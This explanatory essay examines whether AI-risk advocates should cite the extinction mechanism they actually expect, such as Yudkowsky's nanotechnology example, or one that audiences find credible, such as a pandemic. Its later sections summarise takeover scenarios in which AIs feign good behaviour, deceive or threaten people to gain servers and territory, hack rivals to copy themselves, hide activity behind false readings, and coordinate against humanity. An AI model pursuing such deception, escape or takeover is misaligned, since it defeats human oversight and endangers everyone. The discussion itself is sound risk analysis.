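# Sincere belief versus strategic choice of examples in AI risk advocacy

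## What is the dispute about?

Some researchers and campaigners argue that an artificial intelligence far more capable than people could kill everyone. Listeners tend to ask how. One speaker answers with roughly what he expects, which is that the AI would invent machines the size of bacteria, spread them through the air and strike everyone at once. Another speaker, whose views about AI may be exactly the same, answers that it would engineer a pandemic. He may have picked that example because the listener already believes pandemics can happen. Both answers may be honest, but people who agree about the danger disagree about whether choosing an example because the listener will find it believable is good teaching or a mild form of deception.

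*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades, makes the underlying claim that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. The claim does not specify a weapon. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, and a misaligned one pursues goals that its makers did not intend. MIRI reasons that such an AI would have uses for the world's matter and energy, that people would be in the way or could interfere, and that the AI would be able to win. This reasoning does not assume that the AI hates people. The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which MIRI quotes, likewise treat extinction from AI as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, without specifying what an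 AI would use.

A listener who asks "how?" is asking for part of a threat model, which is the speaker's account of how the harm would happen, covering its cause, steps, means and speed. The kill mechanism is the physical means. Two threat models can share a kill mechanism and have little else in common. For example, a terrorist who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help and a superintelligence that releases one for its own purposes both kill by disease, but the causes differ, and so do nearly all the ways to try to prevent them.

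Molecular nanotechnology, the less familiar of the two mechanisms, means machines built to atomic precision, in some designs able to copy themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed it and worked out in *Nanosystems* (1992) what such machines could do, but nobody has built them yet. Proponents cite living cells as evidence that something similar is possible, since an alga is a microscopic solar-powered factory that can double its numbers in less than a day. Drexler's designs would use much stronger materials than protein and, by his calculations, could far outperform biology.

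Neither mechanism was first described as a danger from AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) listed engineered viruses, weapons made with molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent machines as separate dangers of the century. An advocate who needs a means for the AI to use can therefore borrow one from catastrophes that people had already described. Pandemics are much more familiar than self-copying machines, because most adults have lived through a pandemic and nobody has encountered such a machine.

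### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology illustration

The nanotechnology answer spread mainly through Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded MIRI. He set it out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. He had a draft by 31 August 2006, the date at the top of the Korean translation.

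The chapter starts from the objection that an AI, however fast it thinks, can act only as fast as the people it hires. Yudkowsky replies by imagining a human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move at microns per second. Its people would put all their ingenuity into finding the shortest path to faster arms. He then sketches such a path for an AI, which learns to design proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories over the internet, and gets someone to mix them through payment or deception. The mixture forms a crude device, which builds better devices, and so on up to molecular nanotechnology. He imagines the whole sequence taking about a week. The AI gains what he calls rapid infrastructure, a means of acting on the world at large scale and at its own speed. The chapter has no scene of mass killing, but people die because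 the AI can now rearrange all the matter within reach and has no reason to leave them out.

Yudkowsky (2008) qualifies this sketch both before and after giving it. He first warns that predicting specifically how an AI would do harm is risky, and he introduces the steps as "one imaginable fast pathway". Afterwards he calls the scenario "strictly something I am thinking of" and notes that a mind running a million times faster than his would have 19,500 years to think in that week and might well find something better. He also suggests a few improvements, including a faster courier. In a later version he goes through much the same stages and then stops, saying that what comes after molecular nanotechnology hardly matters from a human point of view.

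The best-known version appears in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which gives many reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. It first states that a powerful enough mind with even moderate access to the outside world will have little difficulty gaining overpowering capabilities that do not depend on human infrastructure. Yudkowsky then writes, "The concrete example I usually use here is nanotech". He says he uses it because others have analysed in some detail the least that nanotechnology should be able to do, and "those lower bounds are sufficient to carry the point". The steps follow the earlier outline, from internet access to an emailed order, an unwitting helper, a first crude factory and then a better one. This version adds an ending in which the machines multiply in the open air, enter human bodies unnoticed and strike on a timer.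 He calls the machines "diamondoid bacteria", and critics have questioned whether anyone could build them.

Yudkowsky calls the whole story his "lower-bound model", meaning that it describes a minimum rather than a forecast. Similarly, a chess teacher who shows a beginner the four-move checkmate is showing the least that would be enough to beat him. A grandmaster, who sees further than the teacher does, would probably play something else. Yudkowsky also sets a minimum in his closing comparison, when he says that losing to such a mind looks "at least as deadly as" everybody on Earth falling dead within the same second.

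Yudkowsky has been publishing his views on nanotechnology for most of two decades. He restated them with Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in the book's online supplement *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. They write that the most likely outcome is that a superintelligence works out some technology "at least as powerful as nanotech", after which humanity loses. They add that, for all they know, it would find something faster and more efficient. It is therefore a common simplification to call nanotechnology the mechanism that Yudkowsky privately finds most likely. His position is public, and he and Soares sincerely expect a technology with at least roughly the power of nanotechnology, which may not be nanotechnology itself.

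Calling the example a lower bound does not make it immune to criticism, because a lower bound is still a claim about what can be done. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this when they give it as their best guess that a superintelligence could work out nanotechnology without a very long period of testing. If it could not, the claim is false, even if the story was never meant as a forecast. Yudkowsky also treats the steps in the story as open to evidence. He recalls in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem, and says he has heard less of this since AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. This supports him only in part, because the AI in the story must design new proteins to do particular jobs, which is harder than predicting the shape of a given protein. The story has also kept the same email, laboratory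 and gullible helper over sixteen years, so many readers will take it as a prediction, whatever its author calls it.

### Four uses of an example

Much of the dispute arises because speakers can say "it would do X" about an AI for several purposes, and they seldom say which one they mean.

A speaker who describes X may be predicting it, meaning that he thinks X will happen or is at least more likely than any alternative he can name. This position is the most open to challenge, because every added step lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky explained to the science writer John Horgan that the probability of A and B together can never exceed the probability of A alone. People often judge otherwise. He recalls that at a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of experts gave a higher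 probability to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete breakdown of diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union than another group gave to the breakdown alone. If a story has five steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the full sequence has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to be true, which is a problem for anyone who wants to persuade honestly.

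A lower-bound example commits the speaker to less. He claims only that a superintelligence could do at least X and that X would be enough. Evidence that X cannot be done, or would leave survivors who could fight back, counts against this claim, but evidence that the superintelligence would prefer some other method does not.

A speaker may also offer X as an illustration of one route among many, without being committed to X in particular. Additional routes then raise the chance that at least one works. If there were ten independent routes, each with a one-in-ten chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in his 2008 chapter when he says that an AI which finds one path blocked will choose another. But the 65% figure assumes that the routes are independent. If all ten need an AI that can plan for months without anyone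 noticing, they all fail when that ability is missing, and a long list of examples adds much less than it appears to.

Finally, a speaker may be making a concessive argument, in which he openly accepts the listener's objection for the sake of discussion and shows that the conclusion follows anyway. He might say, "Suppose you are right that nanotechnology is impossible. The AI would still win, and here is how." Yudkowsky and Soares argue this way in their supplement. They say that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument", that humanity would lose even without any such instantly winning technology, and that the takeover story in their book deliberately leaves it out. Someone who reads both texts knows what they expect and that they left it out of the story.

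The two camps disagree about illustration, specifically whether a speaker who expects something like nanotechnology may answer "a pandemic, for instance" and stop there. One camp favours the sincere example, the mechanism the speaker thinks most likely or most representative of what he expects. Its members argue that people who ask "how would it kill us?" are ordinarily asking for a prediction, and that a speaker who knows his answer will be taken as one should not give something else. The other camp defends the tailored example, a mechanism chosen because the audience finds it credible, whether or not the speaker thinks it the most likely. Its members reply that the listener mostly wants to know whether the thing could happen at all, and that a pandemic is a truthful answer to that. The camps have no real disagreement about open concession, and no one thinks it dishonest for a speaker to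 predict what he believes, though some think it unwise.

Examples offered as lower bounds don't fit neatly into either camp. A pandemic can also be offered as a lower bound, and a lower one than nanotechnology. The disagreement is then about whether it is still enough to support the conclusion.

People do not fall neatly into these camps either. The best example of a writer choosing an example with objectors in mind is in *AGI Ruin* itself, a few paragraphs after the nanotechnology. To convey how powerful an AI would have to be to stop everybody else from building a dangerous one, Yudkowsky usually gives the example of an AI that burns all GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He says he would not want anyone to do this. Every feat that he thinks would work lies outside what the public is willing to discuss, so he picked one that he could disown if challenged and that he describes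 as "a mild overestimate" of the power required. Yudkowsky is the person most closely identified with saying what he thinks, yet he chose this example to suit his audience, and he tells them that he did so and why.

### What is at stake

The obvious question is about honesty. A speaker who says that a superintelligence could release a pandemic believes it, but the listener may mistakenly conclude that a pandemic is the speaker's main worry, and the speaker may have foreseen this. Ethicists have long debated whether a true statement can wrong someone by misleading them, and the question still applies when the speaker's cause is good.

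Changing the example can also affect whether the argument is valid, which gets less attention than it should. In Yudkowsky's story, the machines that kill people are made with a technology that can also build whatever the AI needs next. A pathogen can't build anything, so an AI that used one would still face the infrastructure requirement, the condition that it must be able to power, repair and replace its own hardware before it can do without humans. A speaker who replaces nanotechnology with a pandemic may therefore have dropped a step without noticing, and a careful listener will ask who is running the power stations. Advocates argued over a substitution like this in December 2023.

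Either choice of example can lose an audience's trust. At least one sympathetic reader of the 2008 scenario has advised against presenting it to technology executives, machine learning researchers and perhaps policymakers, because it would sound bizarre to them. A speaker whose audience stops listening in the first minute has no later chance to be candid. But *AGI Ruin* is free to read online, so anyone who hears about pandemics from a speaker of Yudkowsky's school can find out in an afternoon that the school usually uses a different example, and may wonder what else in the talk was chosen for effect.

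The last question concerns policy, because people guard against the danger that someone has described to them. Those who fear that malicious users will make pathogens with AI recommend stronger biosecurity and tighter limits on access to the most dangerous models, which are sensible measures against that threat. A legislator who has heard only the pandemic example could reasonably adopt them and consider the problem solved. Under Yudkowsky's threat model, these measures would at most delay the harm, because an AI that finds one path blocked looks for another. Since the 2008 chapter, his remedy has been to build an AI that does not want to hurt people, or else not to build it.

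## Why do some advocates name the mechanism they think most likely?

The most prominent defenders of plain speaking about AI have written very little about how a superintelligence would kill people. They want people to say how great they think the danger is and what they want governments to do about it. Someone defending an advocate's choice to name the mechanism they think most likely can still use the same reasons, though some of these reasons apply much better than others when the mechanism is nanotechnology.

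Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-writer Gabe published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* in October 2023. They had talked to politicians, investors and AI safety researchers about halting progress towards artificial general intelligence. They report that too many of these people wanted a halt but publicly asked for something milder in order to be taken seriously. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, even when every sentence is true. They were particularly angry about responsible scaling policies, under which a company keeps building stronger models but promises to add safeguards or stop if tests show certain dangers.

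MIRI began addressing the general public in the same year, with a TED talk and an article in *TIME*. Its communications manager, Gretta Duleba (2024), explained its tone in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and save up credibility, but she declined, writing that MIRI was "simply telling the truth as we know it". MIRI's president, Soares (2025), followed with *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay for people who work on AI policy.

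Soares takes up the same theme in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page in the online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky. He lists the subjects that he thinks worried people hide behind, such as job losses, terrorists who use ChatGPT to make pathogens, and the water that data centres consume. All of these are different threats from the one he fears. A speaker who warns that a superintelligence may kill everyone, and adds that it could do so with a pandemic, has hidden neither the danger nor its source, so the case against that speaker has to rest on something narrower than concealment.

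### Listeners can check the reasoning

If advocates name the mechanism that persuades them, someone who knows the relevant science can test it. Refuting a mechanism they don't rely on, even completely, would leave their real reasons untouched.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. She also thinks that if it could, there is an 80% chance that nanotechnology would be enough to do it. If a chemist then convinces her that nanotechnology cannot work, her confidence that a superintelligence could defeat humanity should drop from 50% to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17%. If she had given nanotechnology only a 20% chance of being enough, her confidence should drop only to about 44%. She therefore learns more from testing the mechanism she thinks most likely to work.

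MIRI gives a related reason for continuing to talk to technical people, even though legislators matter more to its plans. It wants to put itself "on trial" and thinks only technical audiences can hold it to a high enough standard. Nearly the same reason applies to naming a kill mechanism, because a mechanism is a technical claim that chemists and engineers are best able to judge.

But the mechanism a speaker expects may not be the one his conclusion depends on. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, hold that humanity would lose even without nanotechnology. If a listener accepts that and gives nanotechnology only a 10% share in the calculation above, learning that it is impossible lowers her estimate from 50% to 47%. A critic who has spent weeks on the chemistry may reasonably feel that the example was a decoy, although nobody deceived him. A speaker who wants others to check his reasoning has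 to tell them what he expects and how much he would change his mind if that proved impossible.

### Hidden beliefs look shameful

Soares thinks listeners will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as embarrassing if the speaker seems embarrassed by it, but are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and feared that a self-improving superintelligence might wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years.

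The story is memorable, but it involves only one official at one dinner. The supplement includes a nearly identical reply from an official, this time to guests who had brought up AI-assisted terrorists, and both accounts may well describe the same evening. Soares also says he is not free to share all the details of such dinners.

Leahy and Gabe are more concerned with the effect on other speakers. The range of views people can voice in public without seeming extreme, often called the Overton window, depends partly on who voices them. When those who privately favour a halt keep quiet, the few who ask for one look like cranks. Leahy and Gabe say people have often told them that they are a minority even within AI safety.

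Some of the people Leahy and Gabe criticised replied that they had hidden nothing. The researcher Paul Christiano, whom they had singled out for the "loudest silence", wrote beneath their post that he often says the risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly, and that he usually adds that this would be costly and politically hard. Another commenter doubted that the post's targets held the views it attributed to them, since many of them think measures short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%. So some of what Leahy and Gabe took for concealment was probably disagreement. Anyone who accuses a speaker of citing a pandemic to avoid mentioning nanotechnology risks the same mistake, because the speaker may think a pandemic is more likely.

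The point about shame does apply to mechanisms. If everyone who expects nanotechnology talks about viruses instead, the next person to mention nanotechnology will sound stranger. But Soares's remedy works less well for mechanisms. He advises speakers to ask a dismissive listener what he knows that Nobel laureates, heads of AI laboratories and the most cited researchers in the field do not. Those people have warned about the danger from AI, but they have not vouched for self-copying machines. Most scientists who have looked at Drexler's designs for such machines are extremely sceptical of them, so a chemist asked the same question about nanotechnology would have plenty to say.

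In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one reader suggested that not seeming ashamed is mostly a special case of being personally confident. If so, a speaker could get the same benefit using a pandemic as his example, as long as he spoke with complete confidence.

### One story for every audience

MIRI wants to reach legislators and their staff, the advisers they consult, the general public and technical specialists, and it expects these audiences to overlap. It pictures a newcomer who hears about the danger on a talk show, looks up the website or a book, and then subscribes to the newsletter. If the talk show featured a pandemic and the website featured nanotechnology, the newcomer MIRI hopes to attract would be the person most likely to notice the inconsistency.

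Duleba believes that audiences are tired of politics as usual and "know when they're being manipulated". She says many people at more cautious organisations agree with MIRI in private but give a watered-down version in public. Soares thinks a listener might notice the manipulation because an argument that the speaker considers secondary will tend to sound slightly wrong, for the same reasons that the speaker considers it secondary. For example, a speaker who describes a pandemic, but thinks it would leave an AI without anyone to maintain its hardware, must either raise that difficulty himself or hope that nobody else does.

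Advocates have a reason to give every audience the same example, since they then have no separate versions to keep track of. Using the pandemic example everywhere, including in their most technical writing, would be just as consistent. Consistency favours nanotechnology only for someone who has already published that example, as Yudkowsky has.

Telling one story also doesn't mean telling all of it each time. Duleba's plan included a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complexity that the book would have to leave out, so someone still had to decide what belonged in the book. Duleba accepts that MIRI may lose some invitations in the short term by being blunt, and she expects its reputation for straight talk to survive. She offers no measurements to support this, and says that the effect of op-eds, podcasts and interviews is hard to measure. Experiments on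 trust could test whether listeners punish a discrepancy when they find one.

### Officials need to know the scale of the threat

MIRI wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Legislators usually compromise, and MIRI fears they will weaken any ordinary AI bill until it protects no one. It expects strong enough laws only if policymakers "actually get it", meaning they understand that misaligned systems smarter than humans would kill everyone, including the policymakers' own children. Soares adds that there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar worries, such as deepfakes or bioterrorism, to the real one.

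Soares and a friend disagree about whether events have borne this out. The friend helped write SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The drafters didn't do this, the legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. The friend concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares noticed that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were objecting to AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies, and concluded that politicians had never understood what the bill was for. He asks why the drafters would request annual reports if they really thought everyone might die. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views.

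Soares regards the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as better evidence. He recalls that he and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, and one said that he had no time. The other, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's joint AI centre, gave a qualified statement and remained sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction. Soares acknowledges that the rest of the evidence is selective. Famous people he emailed cold seldom replied, and most AI professionals and elected officials declined to comment. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising, but pointed out that what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

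These endorsements, Soares's best evidence for candour, suggest that a blunt warning of extinction can persuade serious people. They are much weaker evidence for naming the most likely mechanism, because the book's takeover story deliberately leaves out nanotechnology.

An official can still learn something from a mechanism that the word "extinction" does not convey. If he imagines a pandemic, he will probably think of quarantines, vaccines and time for governments to respond. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes an ending where nobody has time to respond, so only measures taken beforehand would help. An official ought to know which of these a speaker expects, but the speaker could simply say that he expects no warning and no survivors, and explain the chemistry later.

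### The "diamondoid bacteria" episode

Yudkowsky specified the chemistry from the start, and the response shows how a sincere example can damage an advocate's credibility. titotal, a pseudonymous physicist who runs computer simulations of matter at the nanoscale, came across the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" in *AGI Ruin* and looked it up. titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, found no use of the phrase in the scientific literature. The few results elsewhere online all led back to Yudkowsky, and the earliest was a tweet from September 2021. titotal thought coining the phrase was very unwise because it sounds like an established term, so a reader who looks it up and finds nothing will assume that Yudkowsky is making things up.

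Researchers had, however, worked on a related idea called diamondoid mechanosynthesis. In mechanosynthesis, a tool would push chosen atoms into position, rather than leaving molecules to collide at random until they react, as in ordinary chemistry. From the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, tried to develop this for diamond-like carbon. Its *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the goal as a machine that might fit on a desk and would turn natural gas or propane into atomically precise products. The machine would need electricity and cooling. Yudkowsky's machines run on sunlight and air, so they are considerably more ambitious than what the researchers were trying to build.

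titotal worked through one of the group's simulations. The task was to carry two carbon atoms to a diamond surface, attach them and take the tool away. A bricklayer can simply let go of a brick, but at this scale the tool can only hold the atoms by bonding with them chemically, which titotal compares to laying bricks with glue on your hands. The two atoms attached themselves to the surface easily, releasing about 3 electronvolts of energy. Removing the tool then took about 5 if the atoms were to stay behind, and less if they came away with it. With a germanium tip the atoms failed to stay in four attempts out of five, and with a silicon tip they never stayed. A later paper claimed that the germanium tip worked every time. titotal found this hard to believe, but admitted to not knowing enough about that kind of simulation to judge it.

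Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had started out as a critic. The team began work in 2008, spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few poor images of the surface. Without good images, nobody could have told whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team then moved to silicon and managed to operate a tiny mechanical switch. titotal could find hardly any mention of the diamond work after 2013, and guessed that at the current pace such nanofactories were at least sixty years away, if they were possible at all.

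This is good evidence about what human researchers can do, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made this objection in the comments, asking whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem within a few years. He gave what he called a wild guess of about 50% for some very powerful nanofactory-like technology, but only 5% for one made of diamondoid. titotal replied that experiments would still have to wait for people, deliveries and equipment, and put the chance that the diamondoid version was possible even in principle at 10% or less. The two disagreed strongly about what superintelligences could achieve, but neither expected them to use diamondoid. By specifying diamondoid, Yudkowsky had tied his example to a material that even a sympathetic reader thought unlikely.

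According to titotal, Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent opponent of the effective altruism movement, had already cited the phrase as a reason to dismiss AI risk, calling it "patently ridiculous". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the risk seriously, had mentioned it among the images that made the subject feel unreal to him. The dismissal is a poor argument, because an AI could be dangerous even if this particular weapon is implausible. But defenders of tailored examples predict this reaction, and Yudkowsky's choice of words made it easy, though two readers are too few to show how common it was.

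On 8 November 2023, Yudkowsky commented under titotal's post that he had "mostly shifted" to speaking of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to assemble diamond mechanically. He had already talked about "covalently bonded equivalents of biology" when answering questions after his TED talk earlier that year, so the change was not simply a response to titotal.

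titotal thought the new wording was significantly worse. A covalent bond is one in which atoms share electrons, and it is the most common kind of bond in organic chemistry. Every living bacterium is full of them, so the new phrase does not distinguish Yudkowsky's machines from ordinary bacteria. It also gives the reader nothing to search for. Someone who looks up "diamondoid" will at least find the research that Freitas, Merkle and Moriarty did, whereas someone who looks up "covalently bonded" will find most of chemistry.

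titotal followed this with a longer criticism of Yudkowsky's habit of telling audiences that weak forces akin to static cling hold proteins together. The backbone of a protein is a covalent chain. Weaker forces do much of the work of keeping the chain folded, although some proteins have covalent links there too. titotal worried that such remarks act as a filter for gullibility. A chemist or biologist who hears one will stop listening, and the people who stay will be those who cannot spot the error.

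Yudkowsky replied that talking to the general public is hard, and that a lay audience first needs the idea that flesh is weaker than diamond for a physical reason. Many people assume, without quite putting it into words, that living things are soft in exchange for being able to heal and reproduce. He wants to replace that assumption with a mechanical picture in which a structure is as strong as its weakest joint, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. The harder part, about why evolution cannot reach designs that need several changes at once, has to come afterwards.

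Yudkowsky also withdrew one version of the claim because it was wrong about wood, and admitted to a qualm about bone, whose individual bonds he believed to be about as strong as those in diamond. When a reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that diamond is more brittle than bone, he said he had not expected that and that, if true, it changed his view of which metaphors were valid. A protein engineer agreed with him on the main point, saying that the static-cling picture was literally false but conveyed something important that people often overlook. titotal was not persuaded that a simple explanation had to be inaccurate, and offered a two-sentence alternative in which proteins are folded chains with some weak links and Drexler's machines would have none.

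The episode counts both for and against giving a sincere example. Because Yudkowsky had named something close to what he expected, a physicist investigated it, an experimentalist gave his opinion, and Yudkowsky corrected some of his statements. A vaguer answer would have drawn less ridicule, but people would also have checked it much less.

### Was the new label a kind of tailoring?

Yudkowsky changed only the mechanism's name, so strictly speaking he did not replace a sincere example with a tailored one. But he said he changed it because of how people reacted to the old name, and a defender of pandemic examples would give the same kind of reason.

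The small community that works on molecular nanotechnology uses "diamondoid" loosely for many stiff, strong materials, even sapphire, while most chemists reserve it for a particular family of hydrocarbons. On a charitable reading, Yudkowsky meant the loose sense, and his critics were attacking a narrower claim than the one he was making. In that case, changing to a broader term would have been a correction, because it would describe his belief more accurately.

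The objection Yudkowsky was trying to avoid was fair, because nobody knows how to assemble diamond in this way. He can answer that a superintelligence would find a method or use another material, and listeners can judge that answer for themselves. But the phrase "covalently bonded" makes the question less likely to come up. He was open about the change, as he had been about the burning of GPUs, but he explained it in a comment thread that few of the people who watched his TED talk will ever read.

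Yudkowsky could have used better wording. Kokotajlo asked titotal whether it would help if Yudkowsky just said "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing". titotal vastly preferred this because it accurately reports what Yudkowsky believes and doesn't misuse any scientific terms. The phrase is clumsy, and it would probably still sound like science fiction to a legislator. But it states only what the speaker actually expects, and a skeptic can tell which claim to dispute.

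## Why do others pick an example the audience already finds credible?

The argument over diamondoid bacteria was mostly about chemistry, and people could take part in it without having a view on whether AI is dangerous. People who prefer a familiar example want to keep a listener's attention off such arguments. They think the one important question for her is whether an AI that set out to defeat humanity could do it, and that she can answer it without deciding whether anyone will ever build self-copying machines.

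### Fewer premises to dispute

To believe the nanotechnology example, a listener has to accept several claims, and she may doubt any of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks there is a 25% chance that such machines are physically possible. If they are, she gives a 40% chance that a superintelligence could design them without years of experiments and, if it could, a 50% chance that it could get the first ones made before anyone noticed. Her estimate for the whole route is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 5%.

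The speaker offers an engineered pandemic instead, and the listener already believes that pandemics happen. She gives a 50% chance that a superintelligence could design a disease bad enough to leave humanity unable to resist, and an 80% chance that it could get the disease released. Together these give a 40% chance that it could win, which is eight times her earlier estimate, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

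The speaker may privately assign nanotechnology a probability far above 5%, but defenders of tailored examples see nothing odd in his arguing from his listener's premises. A barrister who believes the alibi may still build the case on the fingerprints if the jury dislikes the alibi witness.

But if she later realises that a pandemic would also kill the people who keep the AI's hardware running, she will lower her 40% estimate and the example will lose some of its advantage.

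### Adding the routes together

A speaker can also offer several routes. If the routes succeed or fail independently, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Suppose the same listener gives 5% to nanotechnology, 40% to a pandemic, 20% to hijacked drones and robots, and 10% to a war that the AI provokes. By her estimates, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 59%.

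The listener's total is 57% if the speaker leaves out nanotechnology and 32% if he leaves out the pandemic instead. Mentioning nanotechnology adds only two percentage points with this listener, and he may spend the rest of the conversation defending it.

But the routes are not independent, because all four need the AI to prepare without anyone switching it off. Say she gives that a 50% chance and thinks every route fails otherwise. For her four original estimates to hold, each route must be twice as likely if the AI does get to prepare, which makes the chances 10%, 80%, 40% and 20%. Her total is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8), or about 46%. Adding more routes can push this towards 50% but never past it. A speaker facing this listener would do better to discuss whether anyone would switch the AI off than to list more weapons.

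### Karnofsky's argument without superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed the off switch at length. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which he published on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022, is the fullest argument on the subject that makes concessions to sceptics. He wrote it because many people find the idea of AI going to war with humans "comical and wild". He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

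Karnofsky postpones the question of why AIs would attack. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and to consider what would happen next. He first summarises the usual answer, taken from Bostrom, in which a vastly superhuman AI hacks, manipulates and invents its way to victory. He says readers who find this convincing can skip ahead. For everyone else, he grants that AIs may never become much more capable than people.

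These AIs instead have an advantage in numbers. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains one can then run many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need. He assumes about 10³⁰ calculations for training and 10¹⁴ calculations per second for running one copy. The computing power used to train the first such system could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year each.

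That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Each copy could do whatever a skilled person can do remotely from a computer. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on existing hardware, until there were billions of them. The headcount depends on two very uncertain estimates, but even a tenth of it would be 30 million workers, and Karnofsky says the report's central figures would make the headcount higher.

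He then addresses the objection that people could simply unplug the servers. He expects companies to spread AIs through the economy because this is profitable. For most of that time, he expects hostile AIs to behave well, much as a discontented population avoids revolt until it sees a chance of winning. To survive an open conflict, they would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and build equipment. They might recruit people to rent it for them, using deception, threats or a sincere promise of good treatment later. They might take over a company's servers and make it look as if they were still doing its work. If they already operated military drones, they might defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

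Once it existed, the headquarters could earn money, expand and become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. Karnofsky leaves the choice of final weapon open and mentions huge quantities of military equipment, control of most of the world's computers, and bioweapons, alone or in combination.

Karnofsky thinks that running very few AIs would not remove the danger. One AI could break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit a few people and grow while looking like an ordinary trading firm. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

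Karnofsky asks people who doubt that something without a body can be dangerous to imagine an enormous and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions also have warning signs and still turn violent quickly. Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AIs, which would keep each other in check. He replies that this does not help if the AIs are willing to side with one another against people.

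That reply shows the drawback of the concession. Karnofsky's argument doesn't require nanotechnology or superintelligence, but it does require AIs across the world to take the same side, preferably including the ones people rely on for protection. Readers who find self-copying machines far-fetched may find a conspiracy among hundreds of millions of programs no more plausible. Karnofsky does state this premise at the start and ask readers to grant it for the sake of argument. He was still making the same concession a year later, in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, with "even if they're no smarter than humans" in the full title.

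### Credible to whom?

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay posted on LessWrong in 2023, still assumes a superintelligence but leaves out the exotic weapons. Skynet is the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing the technicians normal readings. The essay responds to sceptics, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who could not see how an AI would end the human race. It predicts that humanity's defeat would be "downright boring" and argues that replies relying on nanotechnology are probably wrong, because an AI would not need any "magical" technology.

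In its scenario, an AI company relies on an AI adviser it doesn't understand. The adviser keeps supplying improvements, persuades the company to keep it secret, and hacks into rival companies to install copies of itself. It then gets permission to build useful robots, which within a few years run the economies and armies of the major powers. By then, people see only what the AI wants them to see on their screens, as the technicians did in Iran.

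The essay treats this automation as the hard part, since an AI that killed everyone too early would be left with an economy that no longer worked. For the killing itself, it loosely lists options, including military drones, a virus, household robots with knives, and a booby-trapped weapon that the AI supplies to one side in a war. The author doesn't seem to care which one the reader picks. The essay points out that humans have killed about 80% of chimpanzees in roughly a century without really trying, mainly by destroying their habitat, poaching and spreading disease.

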